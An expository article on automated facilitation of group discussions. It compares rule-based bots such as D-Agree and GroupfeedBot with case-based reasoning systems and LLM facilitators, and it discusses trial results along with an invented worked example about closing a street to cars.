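# Automated facilitation of group discussion, from rules and stored cases to large language models

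## What a facilitator does and what a program must do to replace one

A facilitator helps a group discuss a question and reach a decision without taking a side on the content. The facilitator keeps time, invites quiet members to speak, sums up the discussion and brings it back to the topic when it wanders. Companies use facilitators for planning meetings, public bodies use them for consultations, and on many online forums volunteers do the work. Professionals are expensive. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, looked up 316 meeting facilitators in a United States directory and found typical fees of $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

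An automated facilitator is software that takes over some or all of this work. Researchers have built three main kinds. A rule-based facilitator sends prewritten responses under conditions its designers also set in advance. A case-based facilitator searches a store of past discussions for a similar situation and reuses or adapts the response given then. An LLM facilitator uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compose each message from the conversation and sometimes to determine when to send it.

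### Facilitation, moderation and content

Researchers often use "moderation" and "facilitation" interchangeably, but Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*. Content moderation means flagging or removing unwanted posts, such as those that break the law or a platform's rules. Facilitation is broader and includes active attempts to improve the discussion. A moderator can work through posts one at a time, but a facilitator has to follow the whole exchange, because much of what goes wrong in a discussion, such as a shy member staying silent, doesn't produce a post that can be flagged.

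The distinction between facilitation and moderation is hard to maintain in practice. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, asked specialists in computational social science where they would step into a discussion as facilitators. In pilot rounds the specialists often moderated instead, so the researchers had to train them in facilitation tactics before starting the survey. Facilitators on forums also do some policing. Korre and colleagues describe an informal "escalation ladder" that goes from mild tactics to threats and then disciplinary action.

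Phillips and Phillips (1993), in *Facilitated Work Groups*, saw the facilitator's main role as "contributing to process and structure, not content". Alsobay and colleagues similarly divide interventions into process and content. An intervention is any message or action by which a facilitator tries to change the course of a discussion. Process interventions include setting an agenda, keeping time, drawing people in and pulling their points together, while content interventions include arguing for an option or introducing new facts.

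Some moves are hard to classify as either guiding the discussion or supplying content. Robichaux (1993), in *Selection Criteria and Facilitation Training for the Study of Groupware*, a report for NASA, advises facilitators to appoint a devil's advocate to raise counterarguments. If a group member plays the part, the objections still come from the group. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a program that may play devil's advocate itself. When it writes objections to whatever the group favors, it is arguably supplying content.

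### How group discussions fail

Groups often decide no better than individuals, even though their members together know more and can catch each other's mistakes. Three failures explain much of this: members don't share what only they know, a few people dominate, and the group agrees too early.

Psychologists study unshared knowledge with the hidden profile task, a group decision in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) give a small example in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. Three judges must choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones, so A is better. All three judges know A's bad points and B's good points, but A's good points and B's bad points are divided among them, two of each per judge.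 Each judge therefore sees two good points and three bad ones for A, against three good and two bad for B, and prefers B before the discussion begins.

Talking does not reliably correct this, partly because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each of three judges mentions any fact he or she knows with probability 0.4, independently of the others. A fact known to one judge then comes up with probability 0.4, and a fact known to all three with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. People also find it socially rewarding to mention what others already know. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. Even sharing every fact may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent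 evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt report that individuals given a discussion record containing every fact still hardly ever found the best option.

Domination is easier to see. Five people in a one-hour meeting have twelve minutes each if they share the time equally. When they don't, according to Robichaux, members who have to wait for a turn forget their ideas or drop them because the talk has moved on, and concentrating on remembering one idea keeps them from thinking of another. A person can also dominate without talking the most. A subordinate may hold back criticism for fear of reprisal, and a respected expert can silence opposing views by being in the room.

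Early agreement often comes from the preferences that people bring with them. Robichaux notes that groups tend to reach "speedy decisions" before they have considered all sides of the problem, and cites the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba as an example of consensus reached through a faulty process. The three failures also make one another worse. The member who holds the deciding fact may be the one who cannot get a chance to speak, and the others have no reason to ask for that fact once they have agreed.

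### Six decisions

Handbooks for human facilitators break the job into steps. Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, describes a scheme by the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein in which a facilitator observes behavior, infers what it means and decides whether to step in, all before saying anything. *How to Intervene with Groups*, a chapter of the handbook *The Skilled Facilitator*, covers what to say, how to say it, to whom, when, and when not to. Together, these steps involve six decisions. The builder of an automated facilitator must either make each decision beforehand or leave it to the program during the discussion.

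1. Read the discussion. A person in the room takes in words, tone and faces, while a program usually gets a transcript, perhaps with times. Much can come from simple counts. Korre and colleagues mention studies that measure how evenly people speak with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone contributes equally and rises as a few people take over.

2. Judge its state. The same signal can mean different things: a silent member may agree, may have lost interest or may be afraid of the boss. Korre and colleagues concluded in 2025 that LLMs could label argument structure and coherence about as well as people could. The models had more trouble with irony and humor, and with properties that belong to a whole discussion, such as the diversity of its views.

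3. Decide whether to speak. Participants get annoyed with a facilitator who interrupts too early or too often, and one who waits too long may find that the discussion has already derailed. There is no agreed standard for the right moment. Tsirmpas and colleagues found three in use: the point at which the discussion would otherwise escalate, the point at which a professional would have spoken, and any point at which observers agree that someone should step in. The escalation standard gives researchers clear data, but it leaves out summaries, introductions and everything else a facilitator does while nobody is fighting.

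4. Choose the kind of intervention. The options include summing up, inviting someone to speak, restating the rules and challenging an assumption. No list has general acceptance. One data set that Korre and colleagues describe has 19 types of intervention under seven roles.

5. Word it. Small differences matter here. Robichaux advises facilitators who are asking for ideas not to offer sample answers, because samples narrow what people think of. Specific questions help a group settle what a term means, while open ones bring out each member's own view.

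6. Choose whom to address. A message that the whole group sees is group-level facilitation, and a private message to one member is individual-level facilitation. "We haven't heard from everyone yet" and a quiet word to the one person who has not spoken pursue the same aim, but only the private message spares that person the attention of the others.

Mistakes in one step carry into the next. If a program interprets a frightened silence as agreement, its summary of the group's "consensus" may be harmful even if it is fluent and well timed.

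### Electronic meeting systems

People used computers in meetings long before anyone tried to automate these decisions. Douglas Engelbart's team at the Stanford Research Institute began work on software for groups in the early 1960s. In the 1980s, the universities of Arizona and Minnesota and Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built what came to be called electronic meeting systems. In the most complete version, each participant sat at a computer in a special room with a large shared screen. Robichaux describes three features designed to address common problems in meetings. Parallel entry let everyone type at once, so nobody had to wait for a turn. Anonymous entry let people criticize a superior without fear. A group memory saved every comment for everyone to read.

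Some of this worked, and for the reasons the designers expected. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada found that groups of four who typed in parallel produced more good ideas than groups of four who spoke aloud. When the researchers built a delay into the software to imitate waiting for a turn, the advantage disappeared. In an experiment at the University of Arizona, anonymity made groups more critical and probing but did not improve their overall performance. IBM used such systems at 33 sites with more than 15,000 people, and a study of that experience estimated that one hour in an electronic meeting did the work of 2.61 hours in an ordinary one. Laboratory results were more mixed than these field reports, with some experiments finding better decisions and others finding no difference.

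The systems changed how contributions were collected and presented, but a person still had to facilitate by watching the group, choosing the next activity and stepping in when something went wrong. IBM concluded that one meeting center needed a staff of five: a manager, two facilitators, a facilitator in training and a technician. Robichaux also reports an experiment in which groups that used the software felt better about the process and the outcome when an active facilitator was present.

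The other source of guidance was a procedure fixed beforehand. Hiltz, Dufner and colleagues (1996), in *Distributed Group Support Systems*, treat a facilitator and a written agenda as two ways of giving a group structure. In most of their five experiments, groups worked together online for a week or more, with members logging in when it suited them. Imposed procedures had little or no effect on these groups, though similar procedures had helped groups that met face to face. The online groups had time to adapt the system to their own habits, and a written agenda cannot adjust to those changes.

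Phillips and Phillips argued in 1993 that a facilitator can attend better to the group if a computer stores, sorts and passes on information. They wrote that the facilitator's key functions, which were observing, attending, staying aware of feelings and intervening, "cannot, of course, be carried out by computers" (quoted by Alsobay and colleagues). This follows from their view that a group has an emotional life, which the facilitator understands by watching gestures and relationships and by noticing his or her own feelings.

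Alsobay and colleagues reply that programs have since become arguably good enough at these functions to be useful in practice. How well this answers the objection depends on the medium. In a text chat, a human facilitator cannot see faces either, so both work from the same transcript. When a group meets in person, a program that receives only the words misses much of what Phillips and Phillips wanted a facilitator to observe.

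### What each kind of program fixes in advance

The three kinds of automated facilitator differ in how many of the six decisions their designers make before the discussion begins.

| Decision | Rule-based | Case-based | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the discussion | Fixed categories or counts | Fixed set of features | Open: the model processes the transcript |
| Judge its state | Fixed conditions | Closest stored case, by a fixed measure of similarity | Open, though the prompt may list cues |
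| Decide whether to speak | Fixed conditions | A match in the store, or a human facilitator | A fixed timer in some systems, open in others |
| Choose the kind of intervention | Fixed | Whatever the stored case contains | A fixed menu in some systems |
| Word it | Templates (prewritten messages, sometimes with blanks) | The stored response, perhaps adapted | Open |
| Choose whom to address | Fixed | Whatever the stored case contains | Fixed in some systems |

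A rule-based facilitator thus sets all six in advance, and the discussion determines only which prepared response it sends. Gu (2021), in *Automated Facilitation Support in Online Forum*, observed that most existing techniques could handle only tasks that static rules can define, and proposed using stored cases to get around this limit.

The designers of a case-based system decide how to describe a discussion and how to measure its similarity to another. The system's response then depends on which past discussions it has stored. *A Case-Based Reasoning Approach for Facilitating Online Discussions* (Gu, Moustafa and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses IBIS, a scheme that sorts contributions into issues, ideas, pros and cons, to retrieve past discussions with a similar structure. It was meant to support human facilitators rather than replace them, and its first task was to find the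 influential users in a forum.

LLM facilitators let the model choose its wording, but they differ in how much else they let it decide. Alsobay and colleagues tested one that sent a message to the whole group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure that everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons. The designers had therefore fixed the timing, the audience and most of the choice of intervention in advance. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* leaves more to the model, which scores three kinds of intervention from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment: a summary, a nudge to quiet or off-topic members, and devil's advocacy. But the model can choose only from those three, and the prompt gives it rules of thumb for the scores, such as a lower score for a summary when the group has just had one.

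*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) has an LLM write the facilitation rules instead of the designers. The LLM reviews recorded discussions and draws lessons that each link an observable signal, such as a long gap or a pointed remark, to the move it calls for. The lessons go into a playbook, a written list of rules for facilitating later discussions. The designers still restrict what a lesson may contain, ruling out participants' names, the vocabulary of a particular task and the exact words to say.

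## Rule-based facilitators: sorting posts and sending templates

A rule-based facilitator sends prewritten messages in response to set triggers. In some programs, the trigger is the kind of post a participant has just written, such as a proposal or an objection. Others use word counts and time rather than content.

D-Agree, a Japanese platform for large online discussions, takes the first approach. Human facilitators ran the discussions on its predecessor, COLLAGREE, but had trouble keeping up, as some threads collected more than a thousand posts. In *An Agent that Facilitates Crowd Discussion*, Ito, Hadfi and Suzuki (2021) describe the program they built to facilitate discussions on D-Agree.

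### How D-Agree sorts posts

The D-Agree agent relies on IBIS, which Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised around 1970 for planning groups whose problems are hard to define at first. In IBIS, an issue is a question to be answered, an idea is a possible answer, and pros and cons are arguments for and against an idea. Each contribution attaches to the one it addresses, and ideas and arguments can raise new issues, so a discussion grows into a tree with the main question at its root. If someone asks how to reduce congestion in Nagoya and someone else suggests a traffic tax, the tax becomes an idea under the congestion issue.

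The tree makes gaps easy to find, such as an issue with no ideas under it or an idea with no pros. The agent follows four steps to try to get people to fill these gaps.

1. Once a minute, the program checks for new posts. It waits until participants have added a set number, normally three.
2. A classifier labels the latest post as an issue, idea, pro or con and links it to the post it addresses. The classifier is a neural network that learned from discussions people had labeled by hand.
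3. The program looks up the rules for that label. There are about 200 rules in all, which the researchers put together after consulting professional facilitators.
4. The program picks a suitable template at random, fills in the participant's name if the template has a blank for it, and posts the message as a reply.

The agent mostly uses its templates to ask for the type of post that would come next in the tree. After an issue, it may post "What can we do to solve it?" After an idea, it may post "That is a good perspective. Anybody else agree with your idea?" If an idea has few pros, it can post "What are the merits of this idea?"

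All of this depends on labeling posts correctly. Ito and colleagues report an F score above 0.80 for issues. The F score combines the share of posts labeled as issues that really are issues with the share of real issues that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. About 88% of the links that the program drew between posts were correct. Human annotators don't fully agree on the labels either. They reached 0.66 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

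The researchers credit much of this accuracy to having only four categories, but many ordinary posts, such as greetings and jokes, fit none of them. The agent answers these with generic messages meant to leave the course of the discussion unchanged.

### Counting words and watching the clock

A program that relies on counts and times does not need a classifier. *Bot in the Bunch* (Kim, Eun and colleagues, 2020) describes one such program, GroupfeedBot, designed for the messaging application Telegram after a survey of 65 people about their group chats. Respondents complained about slow replies, members who read without writing, and members who wrote constantly. They also found it hard to keep track of who thought what.

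GroupfeedBot has a simple response to each complaint. It sets a time limit and posts a warning when about a quarter of the time remains. Early in the discussion, it addresses each member who has written nothing by name and asks for their opinion. If the person replies within 90 seconds, the bot posts "Thanks for your opinion." Otherwise it posts "Please tell me later" and moves on. Later it asks the member who has written the fewest words to give more reasons. It also posts short summaries made up of important sentences that an older algorithm picks from the chat.

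The same group's next chatbot, DebateBot, added a fixed order of stages. Kim, Eun and colleagues (2021), in *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion*, had participants state their opinions individually and spend two minutes writing down their reasons before they saw anyone else's. Participants then shared their views in turn and had ten minutes of open discussion. With one minute left, the bot told them to agree on a group answer. The private start is meant to prevent early agreement, since people who have already written down a reason are less likely to adopt the first opinion they hear. But DebateBot can't judge the replies it gets, so it thanks a silent member who answers a prompt with "zzz" in the same way as one who makes an argument.

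Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, used a more exact rule for identifying quiet members. Every six minutes, their program counts how many messages and how many different words each person has written. It converts each count *x* to a z-score, *z* = (*x* − group mean) / standard deviation, which shows how far the person is from the group's average. Whoever has the lowest score on either count gets a message, with ties broken at random. One template asks for the person's opinions, and another, for people whose messages are short, asks for more explanation. Because the rule compares members with one another, the program will prompt someone every six minutes even when everyone is contributing about equally.

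Similar rules can run a spoken discussion. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes a video platform where people queue to speak for 45 seconds each. The software keeps a timed agenda, asks whether the group wants to move on, and nudges people who have not taken part. It also automatically scores each speaker's words for offensiveness. When the score passes a threshold, the platform asks everyone else whether the speaker is being offensive, and if most say yes, it cuts the speaker off for a few minutes.

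### An invented example: closing a street to cars

In this invented example, five residents, A to E, discuss traffic on Mill Street in a group chat. A writes, "Children can't cross Mill Street safely. What should we do about the cars?" B proposes, "Let's close it to cars at weekends." C objects, "Then the shops couldn't get their deliveries." B replies, "Right, because no van has ever turned up before ten in the morning."

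D and E have written nothing. D runs the bakery on the street and knows that the shops there get their deliveries on weekdays, which would settle C's objection. E has doubts about the closure but doesn't want to be the next target of B's sarcasm.

If the D-Agree agent is set to respond after every three posts, it would respond to C's objection, which is the third. The classifier should label the objection a con. In a trial by Ito and colleagues, the agent usually replied to cons by turning the objection into a new issue, so a likely message here is "What can we do to solve it?" This is a good question because it moves the group from whether deliveries are a problem to how to handle them. A human facilitator might well ask the same thing.

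B's sarcastic reply is harder to classify. Taken literally, it means that vans never come early, which supports C, but B means that vans could deliver before the closure starts each morning. A classifier that goes by the wording could easily record this useful idea as a second con against B's own proposal. If the classifier did label it an idea, the agent might reply, "That is a good perspective. Anybody else agree with your idea?" C would probably think the program was taking B's side. Neither label would record B's rudeness to C.

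In this case the agent would post nothing yet, because it has to wait for two more posts. With a setting of five posts, as in some of the researchers' sessions, it would not have posted at all so far. No setting would help D and E, because the agent replies to posts and they have not written any.

GroupfeedBot would prompt both D and E. D might then mention the weekday deliveries, but the template asks only for an opinion, so D could answer "Fine with me" and receive the bot's thanks without bringing them up. E would also have to answer in front of B.

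The z-score rule from Do and colleagues would also find the two silent members. The five residents have written 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0 messages, which gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.75. D and E tie at (0 − 0.8) / 0.75, or about −1.07, so the program picks one of them at random. If it picks E, D gets no prompt for at least another six minutes. A private message would spare E some embarrassment, but in another version of the program the agent instead asks the most active member, here B, to bring in the quiet one.

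With a minute left, DebateBot would ask for the group's answer, as designed, whether or not anyone had dealt with the deliveries.

### D-Agree compared with human facilitators

*An Automated Multi-Phase Facilitation Agent Based on LLM* (Dong, Ding and Ito, 2024) presents a successor to the D-Agree agent. It cites Ito and colleagues for the claim that earlier work had proved the original agent better than human facilitators. The cited paper does not support this, since it describes two trials in which the agent did about as well as people on most measures and worse on some. An earlier summary, *D-Agree* (Ito, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020), said only that the agent "worked well compared with human facilitators".

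The first trial was a public consultation on the future of Nagoya, held online in November and December 2018. The city's daytime town meetings had drawn mostly older people, and the online discussion attracted younger ones. The discussion had 157 registered participants and 432 posts, 144 of them from the facilitators. It covered five themes, each with its own arrangement.

| Theme | Facilitator | Facilitators' posts | Participants' posts | Ideas |
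|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and diversity | People using their own methods | 43 | 38 | 37 |
| Childcare | People following IBIS | 21 | 35 | 29 |
| Disaster prevention | Agent | 24 | 64 | 39 |
| City environment | Agent | 18 | 52 | 27 |
| Appeal to industry and the world | People and agent together | 38 | 99 | 101 |

Participants wrote the most on themes where the agent and human facilitators worked together, less where the agent worked alone, and the least where the humans worked alone. Average satisfaction ranged from 3.2 to 3.7 out of 5 and was also highest for the combination. Ito and colleagues think the two complement each other because the agent can reply to many posts quickly, while human facilitators write more considered comments.

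The facilitator and the theme changed together, and with only one discussion per theme, their effects cannot be separated. Perhaps people in Nagoya had more to say about attracting industry than about human rights. The researchers acknowledge that some topics produce more ideas than others.

Their second trial was better controlled. Graduate students from 22 Japanese universities formed two groups of 10 or 11 and held six rounds of discussion, each lasting 45 or 60 minutes. In every round, both groups discussed the same question, one with a human facilitator and the other with the agent. The students knew they had a facilitator but not whether it was a person or the agent.

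The agent responded about 58 seconds after a participant's post on average, compared with 378 seconds for the human facilitators, and it posted 33 messages per discussion, compared with their 23.5. The students wrote about the same amount either way, averaging 123 posts with the agent and 119 with a person. Over all six rounds, they produced 393 ideas with the agent and 391 without it. The number of contributions that fit no IBIS category rose from 102 to 168.

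The agent's requests for objections also seem to have been less effective than those of human facilitators. The human facilitators made 17 requests and got 15 objections in reply, while the agent made 41 and got 17. These numbers are small, and the agent may have asked when nobody had any objections left. Still, they suggest that people find it easier to ignore a templated request.

The questionnaire results were consistent with this. Students rated the two kinds of discussion equally as a method, at 3.68 out of 5, and were happier with how often the agent posted. But they found it easier to post with a human facilitator (3.98 against 3.45) and felt more need for one (4.22 against 3.61). The researchers suggest that the sessions were too short for it to matter that the agent doesn't tire. This is plausible, but the trial could not test it.

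Haqbeen, Ito and colleagues also used D-Agree at a larger scale, with Afghanistan's Ministry of Public Health in the spring of 2020 (*A Contribution to COVID-19 Prevention through Crowd Collaboration using Conversational AI*, 2021). The 1,101 registered participants were 588 health workers, 492 other citizens and 21 COVID-19 patients. The agent wrote 367 of the 426 facilitation messages, and human facilitators wrote the rest.

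This shows that the program can do most of the work in a real consultation under hard conditions, but not that it improved the discussion. The researchers report that users were satisfied, but they had no comparison group and left that for future work. Their counts also raise a question about how much the rules can accomplish. The agent's templates ask for solutions, yet the classifier labeled 912 of the participants' 1,620 posts as issues and only 102 as ideas, or about nine issues for every idea. In Nagoya there had been about five ideas for every issue. Part of the gap may come from the labeling, but the likelier explanation, which the researchers give for Afghanistan, is that people in a country with a war and an epidemic had many problems to report.

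### Trials of prompts and timers

Kim and colleagues first tried GroupfeedBot on 25 people in six small groups, mainly to get their opinions. Participants liked the time limits and said the summaries reminded them of points they had forgotten. The researchers then compared two groups of ten, one with GroupfeedBot and one with a basic bot that only gave instructions. Each group did four tasks: estimating quantities, planning a day trip, debating a moral dilemma and solving a social problem.

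The group with GroupfeedBot used a wider vocabulary, which the researchers took as a sign of more diverse opinions, and rated its communication as fairer. Five judges scored the quality of the answers at 6.71 out of 10 with GroupfeedBot and 6.60 without, which was not a significant difference. Participation was more even with GroupfeedBot in the moral debate, with a Gini coefficient of 0.27 against 0.38 (lower is more even), but less even in each of the other three tasks. Only one group used GroupfeedBot and only one went without, so one talkative person could account for any of these differences.

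The DebateBot experiment was larger, with 64 people in 12 groups. Kim and colleagues tested the fixed stages and the prompts to quiet members separately and together, with three groups for each combination. The groups discussed what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident and whether a researcher should restart an AI that asks not to be restarted. Afterward, members gave their opinions privately again, so the researchers could check whether they agreed with the answer their group had submitted.

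With both stages and prompts, 30 of 32 private opinions matched the group's answer. With prompts alone, 25 of 34 matched, compared with 19 of 30 with stages alone and 20 of 32 with neither. Prompts also made contributions much more even, although the total amount of writing stayed about the same. The stages increased the range of vocabulary.

The figure of 30 out of 32 needs some caution. One of the three groups with both features was unanimous before it started, so its members would probably have matched their group's answer anyway. The figure also counts each person twice, once per topic, and treats members of the same group as independent. Neither question has a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups reached better decisions or merely more comfortable ones.

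Do and colleagues studied the narrower question of how a program should deliver the prompt. They recruited 185 people online and split them into 42 groups of three to six. Each group had 30 minutes to write an advertising slogan for a bake sale. The program either named the quiet member or addressed everyone, either in public or in a message only the quiet member could see. A control group got a general reminder that balanced participation matters. The researchers weighted messages by quality before calculating the Gini coefficient. Participants rated intrusiveness and embarrassment from 1 to 7, and the researchers rated the slogans from 1 to 5.

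| Prompt | Gini coefficient | Intrusiveness | Embarrassment | Slogan rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, names the member | 0.19 | 3.75 | 3.91 | 3.02 |
| Private, names the member | 0.11 | 2.89 | 3.38 | 2.95 |
| Public, addresses everyone | 0.10 | 4.06 | 3.58 | 2.90 |
| Private, addresses everyone | 0.13 | 3.76 | 3.23 | 3.12 |
| General reminder | 0.15 | 4.34 | 4.12 | 3.57 |

Public naming led to the least even participation, although the researchers had expected it to work best because it puts the most social pressure on the quiet person. Naming the person privately and addressing everyone publicly both did significantly better than public naming, and better than the general reminder. Participants' comments help explain why public naming did poorly. Twenty people who had experienced it mentioned embarrassment or withdrawal, and some said that a person might answer the prompt once and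 then retreat. However, people found private messages easy to ignore.

Asking an active member to invite the quiet one caused less embarrassment than naming the quiet member publicly (2.93 versus 3.91), but did not balance participation any better. Some active members were busy with the task and ignored the request. Others rewrote the template to fit the conversation better than the program could have, for instance by asking the quiet person which slogan they liked best so far.

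None of the prompts had a significant effect on the slogans. The groups with the general reminder had the highest average rating. The researchers suggest that writing a slogan may be too easy a task to benefit from everyone's help. The result still agrees with the GroupfeedBot trial, where participation and satisfaction changed but the quality of the answers didn't.

Counting rules also sometimes pick the wrong people. A member who is thinking hard, or who writes short but useful messages, gets the same low count as one who has lost interest. Do, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied such mistakes in *To Err is AI* and concluded that a stricter rule prompts fewer people who don't need it but misses more who do. Where unnecessary prompts are common, they recommended having the agent repair the mistake in the conversation.

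### What fixed rules do well

For a city or a ministry, the main attraction of a rule-based facilitator is that staff can read every message it can send before the discussion starts. The program will not invent a fact, make a promise on the ministry's behalf or insult anyone in unapproved words. It can still send a template at a bad moment, as B's sarcasm shows, but the harm it can do is limited. The organizers can also tell participants exactly what the rules are. A rule such as "If you haven't written anything after ten minutes, you will get an invitation" is easy to understand and check.

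Fixed templates also let the program ask for drawbacks without supplying any, so the objections have to come from the group. The program still isn't perfectly neutral. In the student trial, the D-Agree agent responded to ideas by asking for cons 25 times and for pros 11 times, which could put new proposals at a disadvantage. But anyone with the log can count these requests, and the designers can adjust the balance by changing the rules.

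Designers can also use the log to trace individual mistakes. If the agent congratulates someone on a sarcastic remark, they can see which label the post received and which rule that label triggered, and then tell whether to fix the classifier or the template. The classifier is the least transparent part, because a neural network gives a label without a reason, whereas a participant could verify a counter by hand.

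People may accept prompts from a simple program that they would resent from a colleague. Participants in the GroupfeedBot trial said that asking a quiet member to speak can feel like an attack when another member does it. One told Kim and colleagues, "We can't blame the bot because it is totally objective." That overstates the bot's objectivity, since a word count favors people who write at length. But the bot applies the same rule to everybody, so nobody has to wonder whether a prompt is motivated by personal dislike.

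Rules also need little computing power. Counting words takes almost none, and looking up a template takes less than composing a new message. This matters most for very large consultations. The team behind the Stanford platform hopes to have hundreds of thousands of small groups deliberating at once, and Alice Siu of Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy told Stanford HAI that training thousands of human moderators for this would be too hard.

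Fixed rules are still used alongside newer methods. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on AI systems that adapt to the people they work with, most of them about one person and one system. Nine of the works used a learned policy to decide when and how to intervene, and six used a rule or a threshold.

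## Case-based facilitators: reusing what worked in a similar discussion

Someone had to foresee the situation behind each of D-Agree's rules. A case-based facilitator draws on past discussions instead.

Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's research at Yale University in the early 1980s. Engineers have since used it for medical diagnosis, equipment selection and customer help desks, but it is much rarer in facilitation. *PTFA* (2025), which presents an LLM facilitator, still describes most existing systems as rule-based and static.

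### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divided the method into four steps that became its standard description.

1. Retrieve. The program describes the current situation and searches its store for the most similar past case.
2. Reuse. It takes the solution from that case, either unchanged or adapted to the new situation.
3. Revise. A person, a simulation or real use tests the solution, and the program or a person repairs it if it fails.
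4. Retain. The program saves whatever is worth keeping from the experience, including failures, for next time.

Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who examines a new patient, remembers a similar one from two weeks ago, and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. This makes sense if the two patients share important symptoms, but not if they only have the same hair color.

*A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) defines a case as C = (P, S, R), where P is the problem, S the solution and R the result. In facilitation, P would describe the state of the discussion at one moment, such as how many members are silent and whether an objection is still unanswered. S would be the intervention, including its wording and audience, and R would be what happened next.

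Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006) note in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* that most case-based reasoning systems store only the problem and the solution, on the assumption that the solution worked. That assumption isn't safe for a facilitator, because without a record of what happened next, a question that everyone ignored looks the same as one that rescued the discussion.

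### Finding the closest case

A common way to measure similarity is to compare two situations one feature at a time and take a weighted average:

similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sᵢ is how alike the situations are on feature i, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and wᵢ is how much that feature counts.

Suppose a program describes the invented Mill Street discussion with four features. The topic is streets. The share of residents who have written nothing is 0.4, or two of five. The share of posts by the most active member, B, is 0.5, or two of four. The discussion also contains a hostile remark, since B's sarcasm counts as one.

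The store holds two cases, which are also invented. In the first, ten neighbors discussed parking charges. One had written nothing, the most active member had written 30% of the posts, and everyone was polite. The facilitator asked the whole group what would make the charges acceptable, and three people suggested changes.

In the second, four people discussed opening a library on Sundays. Two had written nothing, and a third had written 60% of the posts and mocked the fourth. The facilitator privately asked each silent member whether there was anything about the library on Sundays that the others should know. One replied that a caretaker already opened the building for a choir, and then told the group this too.

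For the two shares, let the similarity be 1 minus the difference. For the topic and the hostile remark, let it be 1 if the cases match and 0 if they don't.

| Feature | Weight | Parking case | Library case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of members who are silent | 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of posts by the most active member | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hostile remark | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 4.7 / 8 ≈ 0.59 | 6.5 / 8 ≈ 0.81 |

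The program retrieves the library case, replaces the library with Mill Street, and privately asks D and E, "Is there anything about Mill Street that the others should know?" D, the baker, may well mention the weekday deliveries, and E can express doubts about the closure without B seeing them.

If D answers, the program can save the Mill Street discussion as a third case.

### What people still have to do

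The calculation depends on choices that people made beforehand, so it is less objective than it looks. Watson and Marir, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, a review from the same period as Aamodt and Plaza's, call setting the weights the biggest problem with this kind of matching. In the example, nothing about the discussion shows that silence should count three times as much as the topic. If the designers also give the topic a weight of 3, the parking case wins by 0.67 to 0.65. The program would then put a question to the whole group, and E would have to answer in front of B.

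Experts can choose the weights, or a program can learn them from feedback on earlier retrievals. Learning them requires many cases with known results, which a new facilitation case base won't have.

The features also have to be correct. If a classifier labels B's sarcastic remark as non-hostile, the parking case scores 0.84 and the library case 0.56. The remark that D-Agree's classifier could mislabel would therefore cause an error in this program too.

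Adapting the old response takes more judgment than the Mill Street example suggests. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe CHEF, a program that adapts recipes. To turn a beef and broccoli dish into one with chicken and snow peas, it has to swap the ingredients and also add a step for skinning the chicken. Facilitation responses can need similar additions. A private question that worked among neighbors might need a promise of confidentiality when the facilitator asks an employee about a manager's plan.

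LLMs could take over some of this work. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026) cites studies that used them to judge how similar two cases are and to adapt old cases to new arguments.

Judging the result is the hardest part to automate. Aamodt and Plaza point out that this usually happens outside the program, because someone has to try the solution in the real world. A medical treatment can take months to show whether it worked, so they suggest marking such cases as not yet evaluated. A facilitator gets some feedback within minutes, such as whether a silent member replies. It may take much longer to find out whether the group made a better decision, and no one may ever know.

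Even a quick reply is weak evidence that the message worked, since D might have mentioned the deliveries anyway. A stored case records what happened after an intervention, but not what would have happened without it. A store of "successful" interventions will so include some that were followed by a good outcome but didn't cause it.

### Adding a case instead of a rule

The main advantage over rules is that the program can improve without anyone working out a general principle. If a facilitator handles an unusual dispute well, someone can save the episode as it happened. With a rule-based program, the designers would have to decide which features of the dispute mattered, write a rule based on them and check that it doesn't interfere with the existing rules.

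Aamodt and Plaza describe how General Dynamics switched from rules to stored cases. In 1986, the company began developing a rule-based program to help its shipbuilders choose and adjust valves for pipelines. Early tests went well, but the program was soon found to be brittle and hard to maintain. The company built a case-based replacement, using the old rules to organize and fill the first store of cases, and put it into service in 1990. Over about ten months, the replacement handled 20,000 problems and cut costs by roughly 10% compared with the earlier manual procedures. This result is weak evidence about facilitation, because it is far easier to tell whether a valve fits than whether a question helped a group.

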